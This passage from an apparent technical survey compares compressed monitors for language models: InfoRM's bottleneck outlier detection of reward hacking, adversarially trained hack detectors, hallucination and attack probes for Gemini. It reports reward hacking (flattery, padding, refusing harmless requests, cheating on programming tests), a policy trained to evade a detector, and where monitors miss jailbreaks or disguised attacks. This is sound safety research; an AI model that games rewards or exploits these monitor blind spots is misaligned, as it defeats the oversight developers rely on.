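of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 cases at 95% confidence, the margin is ±0.043. If the monitor gets 8% of the test cases wrong, its true error rate is between 3.7% and 12.3%. The formula is the 2019 conjecture without the information term, and it is valid for any monitor, with or without a bottleneck.

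The drawback is that the test cases cannot also be used for training or for choosing β or the alarm threshold. A developer with only 1,000 labelled cases could train on half and test on the other half, which gives a margin of ±0.061. If the developer instead compares 100 finished monitors on the same 1,000 test cases and keeps the best, the margin for that monitor widens to ±0.064.

An overall error rate can hide the failures that matter most. If 1% of cases are harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 1% of the time. The miss rate should therefore be measured separately, on harmful cases only. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses in m independent harmful cases is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/m on the miss rate, known as the rule of three.

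| Harmful cases tested | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

When 1% of cases are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten harmful ones, so even catching all of them leaves open a miss rate of up to 26%. Finding 300 harmful cases would take a random sample of about 30,000. Writing harmful test cases by hand takes less work, but the upper limit on the miss rate then applies only to the kinds of cases their writers would produce.

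The held-out test and all the theorems assume that new cases are drawn independently from the same source as the old ones. A thousand tokens from 50 answers are not a thousand independent cases, because tokens in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If the source changes, an operator can at least repeat the held-out test on new cases.

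## A reward model with a bottleneck, used to detect reward hacking

Held-out tests of a score stop being reliable when developers use that score as the reward in reinforcement learning, because training changes the model's answers to raise the score. Chatbot developers routinely train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its scores as the reward for training a language model. The language model often learns to write bad answers that score well, such as padded explanations or refusals of harmless requests. Researchers call this reward hacking.

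*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put a variational bottleneck inside the reward model and found that reward-hacking answers appeared as outliers in the bottleneck's latent code. Its experiments and a 2025 follow-up show how reliable a compressed score remains when a model is trained against it.

### How InfoRM scores an answer

InfoRM is a language model with the same kind of noisy encoder as VIB-Probe, here with a code of 128 numbers. A small network converts the code into a reward. For each pair of answers, the loss is

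log(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) + β·(K₁ + K₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. K₁ and K₂ are the KL penalties on their codes. Unlike the training of a probe, this training also adjusts the underlying language model.

The best β was 0.1, more than 300 times the value used in VIB-Probe. An encoder that ignored the answers would have zero penalty and a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the same as random guessing. If the trained model's total loss is no higher than that, the penalty β(K₁ + K₂) averages at most 0.69, so K₁ + K₂ averages at most 6.9 nats. The noisy code therefore carries at most about 5 bits about each training answer on average.

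Miao and colleagues also quote a bound on InfoRM's generalization error from earlier work, but the case for InfoRM depends on its experiments. The bound contains the square root of log I(X;Z), which is undefined when the code carries less than one nat. Like the other generalization bounds, it also doesn't cover answers that a model has optimized.

### Hacked answers as outliers

To find hacked answers, the team asked GPT-4 to look for three faults: heavy repetition, refusal of harmless requests, and straying from the question. They then drew two-dimensional maps of the codes. Most of the answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay outside the cloud of answers from the language model before reinforcement learning. The pattern appeared on 16 datasets. The follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), found it again with four language models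 of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets.

The KL penalty plausibly explains this pattern. It pulls the codes of training answers towards a standard normal distribution, but the training pairs probably contain few extreme hacks, so the penalty does little to keep the codes of such hacks near the centre. Nothing in the loss pushes them outwards either, so the pattern is an experimental finding that the bottleneck objective does not guarantee.

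### Measuring the distance

The 2024 measure, the Cluster Separation Index, sorts the new answers' codes into clusters. It takes the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest code of a starting-model answer, multiplies it by the number of answers in the cluster, and adds up the results. If 90 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and 10 form one at a distance of 20, the index is 90·0.5 + 10·20 = 245.

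In one run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared on the maps. The team proposed stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change up to that point. They acknowledged that the method reacts with some delay because it requires generating answers to test prompts.

The published pseudocode also mishandles isolated points. Its clustering routine, DBSCAN, gives them all the same label, and the pseudocode then treats them as one cluster. If two isolated answers lay on opposite sides of the starting cloud, their centre would be in the middle of the cloud, so they would add almost nothing to the index.

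The 2025 paper replaces the index with the Mahalanobis distance D, which takes account of how much the starting model's codes vary in each direction:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here z is the code of the new answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's codes. In one comparison, this distance clearly separated hacked answers from normal ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, which the earlier index uses.

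Miao and colleagues use D as a penalty and as a detector of reward hacking. The penalty changes the reward from r to r − γD, with γ = 0.1 working best. If the starting codes are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the detector flags an answer when a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The share of flagged answers indicates how severe the hacking is.

The 1% false-alarm rate is only nominal because, before the test, the method remaps the codes to make outliers more distinct and drops starting-model answers that lie far from the centre. An operator who needs a known false-alarm rate should set the threshold on held-out answers from the starting model.

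The paper also proves that the penalty is equivalent to a cautious strategy in which training assumes the lowest plausible reward for each answer. The proof assumes a fixed encoder and a reward that is linear in the code. InfoRM computes its reward with a small neural network, so the proof motivates the penalty but does not guarantee that it works.

### Results under optimization

The clearest evidence comes from a simulation in the 2024 paper. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judge, so the researchers could track the "true" score throughout training. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, in some runs after flipping 25% of the labels. With an ordinary reward model, the learned score kept rising while the judge's score eventually fell, whereas with InfoRM both kept rising.

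Without a simulated judge, the teams used GPT-4 to choose between answers from differently trained models. In the 2025 tests, InfoRM won far more often than it lost against an ordinary reward model with no other protection. InfoRM has a harder time against an ordinary reward model with the usual drift penalty, which discourages the language model from moving away from the starting model's token probabilities. The table gives the results of that comparison on prompts that test harmlessness. The remaining comparisons were ties.

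| Language model | InfoRM alone: won / lost | InfoRM with distance penalty: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |

On these prompts, the bottleneck alone did about as well as an ordinary regularizer, though with two of the four models it lost slightly more often than it won. It did much better on helpfulness prompts, winning 62% to 71% of comparisons and losing 9% to 15%. When the team added each penalty to InfoRM, the distance penalty beat the drift penalty easily on helpfulness and narrowly on harmlessness.

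The reward models' accuracy suggests that the bottleneck helped mostly on data from outside the training datasets. On held-out comparisons from those datasets, InfoRM was usually within half a percentage point of the ordinary reward model. On four benchmarks from other sources, where the generalization theorems don't apply, it was ahead with every language model, by 0.4 to 6.2 points.

Miao and colleagues also point to the low share of outliers in runs with the distance penalty. This is weak evidence, because training directly penalizes the distance that determines this share. GPT-4's verdicts are more informative, since GPT-4 was not used in training.

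In another experiment, the language model trained against an ordinary reward model, and InfoRM's code served only to detect outliers. Stopping training when outliers became common gave better answers than the drift penalty. But this experiment did not test the detector under direct optimization pressure, because the reward did not depend on InfoRM's code.

### Whether the outliers need a bottleneck

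Both papers conclude that hacked answers are reliable outliers only in the compressed code. Their evidence is that some outliers in maps of an ordinary reward model's activations were normal answers. Such maps can distort distances, and neither paper gives detection or false-alarm rates for either type of reward model. A stronger test would apply the Mahalanobis distance to the ordinary model's activations, both at full length and reduced to 128 principal components. That would show whether the information penalty matters or whether a shorter vector is enough.

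Uncompressed activations can reveal hacks when a detector has examples to learn from. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to earn high rewards while evading a detector, and repeatedly retrained the detector on the results. The detector takes an ordinary reward model's activations as input. They tested it on 500 good answers and 500 hacks with almost equal rewards. On average, it gave the good answers a 0.89 probability of being genuine and the hacks 0.21.

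Difference-in-means probes, which use the difference between average activations on two sets of examples, are much simpler and also work in some settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* reports that they easily detect reward hacking.

An outlier test's remaining advantage is that it needs no examples of hacks. Trained detectors can do poorly on kinds of hacks they weren't trained on. When Beigi and colleagues trained theirs on flattery or padding and tested it on cheating in programming tasks, or the reverse, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62.

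### Hacks that leave no trace

InfoRM computes the reward from the code alone. If a hack has the same code as a good answer, it earns the same reward, and no measure of distance between codes can separate the two. This can happen whenever the human comparisons don't reveal the fault. If raters like confident false answers as much as true ones, their preferences contain no information about truth, so an ideal bottleneck discards the signs of falsehood, along with those of other unlabelled failures. If raters prefer flattery, the objective favours keeping the signs of flattery in the code and rewarding them.

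*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a related limit for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. Suppose the checker's verdicts are consistent with two accounts of which accepted answers are correct, and hacks occur in only one of them. The training record then has the same distribution under both accounts, so any monitor that uses only that record raises alarms equally often with and without hacks. An outlier detector avoids such limits only by assuming that bad answers look unusual.

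The 2025 test can miss even a hack that changes the code. For a Gaussian code of 128 numbers, D² averages 128 on the starting model's answers, and the 1% threshold is about 168. A hack that shifts the code by three standard deviations in one direction adds only 9 to D² on average, so the test would flag about 4% of such answers. A probe that read only that direction would catch about 75% at the same false-alarm rate, but its designer would need to know the direction in advance.

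The starting model's existing faults are another problem, because they help define what counts as normal. In tests by Beigi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 34% of the time when users wrongly disagreed with it, before any reinforcement learning. Such answers may lie well inside the starting cloud.

The same study used InfoRM as a baseline and covered hacks that Miao's teams had not asked GPT-4 to look for. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

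| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | With drift penalty | InfoRM | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to wrong objections | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.7% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 65.2 | 78.6 |
| Average answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 206 | 157 |
| Cheats on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 36.1% | 18.4% |

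InfoRM prevented about 70% of the increase in flattery and in length, but only 39% of the increase in cheating on programming tests. It prevented more of all three than the drift penalty did, but reduced helpfulness more. The trained detector, which lowers the reward of answers it flags as suspect, did best on every measure of hacking, though these are its developers' own tests.

InfoRM also did well in a second comparison by the same group, reported in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), where it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 14.5%. The best of the four ordinary regularizers tested, a length penalty, reduced them to 16.8%. Excessive refusal is one of the faults on which Miao's teams developed their outlier measures.

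Both comparisons used the 2024 reward model without the distance penalty. They measured how much hacking remained after training, not how many cases of flattery or cheating the outlier test would flag.

Another design, CausalRM, is meant to keep the evidence that a bottleneck would discard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it, in a survey of detection methods, as splitting a reward model's internal representation into two parts. One part holds features that reflect human preferences. The other holds confounding features such as wordiness, and a monitor can check it for signs that the language model is exploiting those features.

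## Monitors made small without an information penalty

InfoRM's developers did not test whether its information penalty matters or whether any short code would work as well. Other teams have built monitors that greatly compress their input without such a penalty, and their results show how well compression alone can work. Compression cannot add information about the label, so any gain must come from making the information it keeps easier for a classifier to use.

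### What a limited reader can use

Mutual information describes an ideal reader who can compute anything from the activations. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a version for readers with limits. One first picks a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y|A) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach from the activations, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can reach from a blank input. The usable information is the difference:

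I_V(A→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|A).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, but otherwise the two can differ. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, although someone who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting the messages raises the usable information without adding any information in the classical sense.

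The same thing can happen with activations. Suppose A consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they differ. Together they determine the label, so I(A;Y) is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 50% every time, so it can use none of that information. Replacing the two numbers with their product, which is −1 exactly when the label is "yes", gives a code half as long and lets a linear probe use the whole bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a step does not violate the data processing inequality, because it only makes existing information more usable.

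This explanation doesn't cover linear compression followed by a linear probe. A linear probe on a projection of the activations is also a linear probe on the full activations, so projecting cannot increase the information that linear probes can use. If projecting improves a linear monitor, the monitor must have had too few labels to find good weights for the full vector.

### Counting the labels a probe needs

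Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, however many examples it takes to find that predictor. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that also depends on how many examples the probe needs. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in batches, and after each batch both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far. Sending a label then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. The description length is the total number of bits needed to send all the labels.

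The table gives invented figures for 1,000 yes-or-no labels.

| Labels sent | Probe on full activations | Probe on a short code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101 to 200 | 90 bits | 40 bits |
| 201 to 400 | 120 bits | 50 bits |
| 401 to 1,000 | 120 bits | 120 bits |
| Total | 430 bits | 310 bits |

Both probes end at 0.2 bits per label, so a test after full training would rate them equal. The description length shows that the short code gets there with fewer labels, which matters to a developer who has only 200. Voita and Titov found their measure more informative and stable than the results of standard probes. (Sefidgaran and colleagues' description length is a different quantity, which counts the bits needed to describe codes.)

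Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, argue that probe losses can violate the data processing inequality and so are poor measures of information. The objection is fair when the question is how much information a layer contains, but someone building a monitor wants a code that is easier to read. The paper's method trains a network to replace a block of activations with one entry from a fixed list of K codes. The code carries at most log₂ K bits, or 8 bits for a list of 256, without noise or an information penalty. The paper uses this method to study planning, but the same limit would apply to a monitor in operation.

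### Directions learned without labels

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) presents LOTUS, a hallucination detector whose compression step does not use the labels. LOTUS reads nine middle layers at every token of an answer. For each activation in each layer, it records the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles over the tokens, and the same two percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose activation vectors have 3,584 numbers, this gives 154,112 numbers per answer, regardless of length.

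LOTUS arranges these numbers in three tables, one each for the maxima, the percentiles and the changes. Each table X has layers as rows and activations as columns, and LOTUS reduces it to

G = Uᵀ X W.

The matrix U blends the nine layers into five (the eight layer changes into four), and W blends the thousands of columns into 64. The team chose both matrices to preserve as much of the tables' variation as possible, an approach similar to principal component analysis. The three reduced tables have 896 entries in total. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, uses these entries to score answers. It is trained on answers labelled by automatic comparison with reference answers.

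The team trained the same kind of classifier on several codes to see what the compression contributes. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100 on two question sets, TruthfulQA and TyDiQA.

| Compression | Numbers per answer | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS with one blend of layers | 192 | 88.04 | 87.41 | 89.07 | 81.32 |
| LOTUS, standard | 896 | 87.76 | 87.82 | 89.22 | 82.47 |
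| Ordinary principal components | 896 | 88.09 | 87.45 | 88.42 | 81.96 |
| Random directions | 896 | 82.87 | 85.38 | 84.32 | 77.24 |
| LOTUS extended to keep rough token order | 7,168 | 86.84 | 87.28 | 89.20 | 80.96 |

Changing the code length between 192 and 7,168 numbers made little difference. Random directions scored 2.4 to 5.2 points lower than the chosen ones at the same length, so a short code is not enough by itself. LOTUS's main advantage over ordinary principal components is that it has fewer fitted coefficients, 1.15 million instead of 45.6 million for Qwen.

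The comparison doesn't show what compression gains or loses because it lacks the most useful baseline, the same random forest on all 154,112 numbers. The nearest substitute is ACT-ViT, a neural network that takes a less compressed grid of layers and tokens as input. LOTUS had the higher AUC in six of eight comparisons, and its lead averaged 1.1 points. ACT-ViT had the higher AUC in both comparisons on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset with 99,600 answers per model. This fits the idea that compression mainly makes up for scarce labels, but it comes from only one dataset, and the classifiers differ too.

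When Sharma and colleagues cut the training questions to 5%, LOTUS lost 8 to 14 points. On reduced training sets it usually still beat ordinary principal components, with an average lead of 0.9 to 2.7 points. They also refitted the directions on the reduced sets, so the experiment did not test the case where an operator has few labels but plenty of unlabelled activations to learn directions from, which would often be the situation in practice. The fixed-encoder theorem does not strictly cover the detector as built, but learning the directions from separate answers would bring it within the theorem.

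The results on changed inputs are limited. The team did not train on one dataset and test on another, but they did keep all ten generated answers to each question on the same side of the split between training and test data. When they allowed answers to one question on both sides, LOTUS's AUC rose by 2.4 to 11.9 points, probably because it could recognize questions it had seen. Even with the stricter split, part of the score on TruthfulQA came from telling hard questions from easy ones. For Qwen, the AUC fell from 88 to 82 when the team compared only answers to the same question.

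A detector trained on one model's codes scored between 44 and 64 on a second model's codes. A linear map between the two sets of codes, fitted without labels to pairs for the same text, brought its score within 1.8 to 6.0 points of that of a detector trained on the second model.

### Rules with four features

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, compress much further. They start with the features that sparse autoencoders find in all 42 layers of the language model Gemma-2-9B, 16,384 per layer. Each feature gets three yes-or-no values, for whether it is active at the last token, anywhere in the text, and at least twice, which makes about 2 million values per text. They rank these values by how much the frequency of "yes" differs between the two classes and keep the top few. They then search for an accurate rule with at most five logic gates, such as AND and OR. The finished rules use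 3.8 features on average. Most tasks had 924 labelled examples for fitting and 100 for choosing among rules.

GateWatch's most striking result is 95.49% accuracy at recognizing five-star Amazon reviews, compared with 89.44% for a probe on all the sparse features of one layer and 89.65% for the best probe on ordinary activations. The order is reversed for mean accuracy over all 24 tasks, as the table shows.

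| Monitor | Input | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best activation probe | layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Probe on 16,384 sparse features | layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch | layer 20, last token | 74.02% |
| GateWatch | all layers, last token | 78.54% |
| GateWatch | all layers, all tokens | 80.49% |

GateWatch was 7.6 points less accurate than the sparse-feature probe when both had the same input. Giving GateWatch more layers and tokens recovered most of that loss, so the final figure reflects both the loss from compression and the gain from extra input. Spanioli and David did not give the uncompressed probes the same extra input.

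The loss comes from the choice of features, because accuracy stayed between 80.4% and 80.6% when the researchers gave the selected features to standard classifiers, including a small neural network. GateWatch beat the sparse-feature probe by an average of 2.6 points on tasks that depend on which topics a text contains, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks that require comparing sentences or judging an answer. The largest deficit was 14 points on truthfulness, though that test had only 99 examples.

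An earlier experiment on detecting sadness in tweets shows the trade-off in choosing how many features to keep. With eight features, 95% of the examples had the same bit pattern as some example with the opposite label, so no classifier could get all of them right. With 128 features, almost no such conflicts remained, but only 7% of the test examples had a pattern that occurred in training, so a classifier that only memorized patterns would have had no basis for labeling the other 93%.

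A five-gate rule has at most six inputs, so its code carries at most 6 bits about the text. Because the gates receive nothing else, this limit holds whenever the alarm runs, unlike the bound on VIB-Probe's noisy code.

The small number of possible rules also gives an error guarantee, which Spanioli and David do not derive. There are about 10³⁵ ways to pick six of the 2 million binary values, and 2⁶⁴ yes-or-no functions of six bits. The natural logarithm of the number of rules is therefore about 125. By the standard bound for a finite list of classifiers, with n = 924 labelled examples and 95% confidence,

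gap ≤ √[ (125 + ln 40) / 2n ] = 0.26.

The bound covers every rule on the list at once, so it holds even though the features were chosen using the labels. It requires the autoencoders and their activity thresholds to be fixed beforehand, as they were here. A held-out test gives a much tighter figure, but the bound is a guarantee for a learned code, and it comes from the simplicity of the rule without any estimate of mutual information.

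GateWatch's practical advantages are smaller than its headline figures suggest. A rule takes 26 KiB of memory, about one four-thousandth as much as the sparse-feature probe with its full encoder, but an ordinary logistic regression on activations takes only 113 KiB and averaged 83.76% accuracy. The rules are short enough to read but can still be hard to interpret. One rule for deciding whether a sentence answers a question uses features that an automatic tool describes as intellectual property, emergency terminology and punctuation. Spanioli and David warn that such descriptions are sometimes wrong, and they did not test the rules on changed inputs.

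### One score for a million tokens

Google's probes for Gemini mainly compress across tokens, since a monitor must reduce as many as a million activation vectors to one score. Suppose a monitor averages the token scores and flags any prompt whose average is above 0. Each token in a 50-token harmful passage scores 4, and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5, so the monitor flags it. In a million-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, so the monitor misses the passage.

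An attention probe takes a weighted average, with larger weights for tokens that look relevant, but the many harmless tokens in a long input may still outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token in the example weighs 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, the average over a million tokens is −0.76. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, it gives 4 at either length.

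Cybersecurity experts curated labeled examples of attacks and of harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The researchers added ordinary user traffic and synthetic conversations. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. Long prompts, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories appeared only in the tests.

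| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest ten-token stretch (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
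| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Using the score of the highest-scoring stretch nearly solved the problem with long prompts and avoided the expense of training on them. The probe trained on long prompts, the closest here to an uncompressed comparison, missed slightly fewer long attacks. The selected probe still has trouble recognizing an attack's meaning. It missed over a quarter of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those disguised as stories.

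The probe that uses only its highest-scoring tokens missed almost nothing but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Longer texts have more chances to trigger a false alarm, so a designer who uses the maximum has to check the false-alarm rate on the longest texts the monitor will process.

Kramár and colleagues saw at most mild overfitting on their validation data, even after 1,000 passes through the training set, so an information penalty would have had little overfitting to reduce. The ordinary attention probe did very well on public datasets where the test inputs resembled the training data, so a conventional test would not have revealed its failure on long prompts.

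Using the probe for most cases and sending only the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Five extra inputs and a recall target

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents working through multi-step tasks. After each of the first six rounds, a probe estimates whether the attempt will fail, and the system stops attempts that score above a threshold. The main mistake to avoid is stopping an attempt that would have succeeded, so the paper sets a target for recall, the share of eventually successful attempts that must survive all six checks. It reports that a lower-dimensional probe met this target more reliably when moved from validation to test data.

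Three probes were compared on a crafting game played by Qwen-2.5-7B, with a strict target of 97%. Each probe was run on 20 random splits of the tasks.

| Probe | Splits that met the target | Lowest recall | Average computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network on activations | 20 of 20 | 97.1% | 17.2% |
| Linear probe on activations | 17 of 20 | 96.0% | 16.7% |
| Linear probe on activations and behaviour | 16 of 20 | 95.7% | 15.5% |

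These results are very weak evidence for compression. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the extra inputs gave their threshold search more room to overfit, but the behavioural information adds only five numbers, such as the length of the latest output, to an activation vector of 3,584. The two linear probes differ by a single split, and the neural network, which has more than 900,000 weights, did best of all. None of the differences is statistically significant.

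A safety margin made a much clearer difference. When the researchers chose thresholds that just met 97% recall on the validation data, the linear probe missed that target on 10 of 20 test splits. Requiring 99% in validation reduced this to three. Those three splits all had validation recall of at least 99.1%, so the researchers could not have spotted the failures beforehand. A formal guarantee again requires a held-out test, with at least 299 successful attempts for a 99% target. If the source of tasks changes, the probe and thresholds need new labelled data.

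### Set against the gains from a penalty

None of these four studies trained a variational bottleneck for comparison, and the VIB-Probe study did not test a projection learned without labels. We can therefore compare only the sizes of the gains. LOTUS led ACT-ViT by an average of 1.1 points of AUC, and VIB-Probe led its strongest competitor by 1.3 to 2.6 points of AUPRC. These gains are similar in size, but the detectors were tested on different models and benchmarks, and AUC and AUPRC are not interchangeable.

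VIB-Probe lost 4 to 13 points without its penalty, and overfitting by its very large encoder is a likely cause. LOTUS avoids this problem by using labels only to train a classifier on 896 numbers. The penalty may therefore have corrected overfitting that a projection would have prevented. GateWatch's loss of 7.6 points on equal inputs is a reason for doubt, because a code chosen by a simple ranking can also discard information the classifier needs.

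A developer could use VIB-Probe's own data to test directly whether the information penalty adds anything to a short code. They could project the same attention-head outputs onto 256 directions learned from unlabelled answers, then train a linear probe on the projections with a tuned penalty on large weights. They could then compare its scores with VIB-Probe's on the same splits and altered images.
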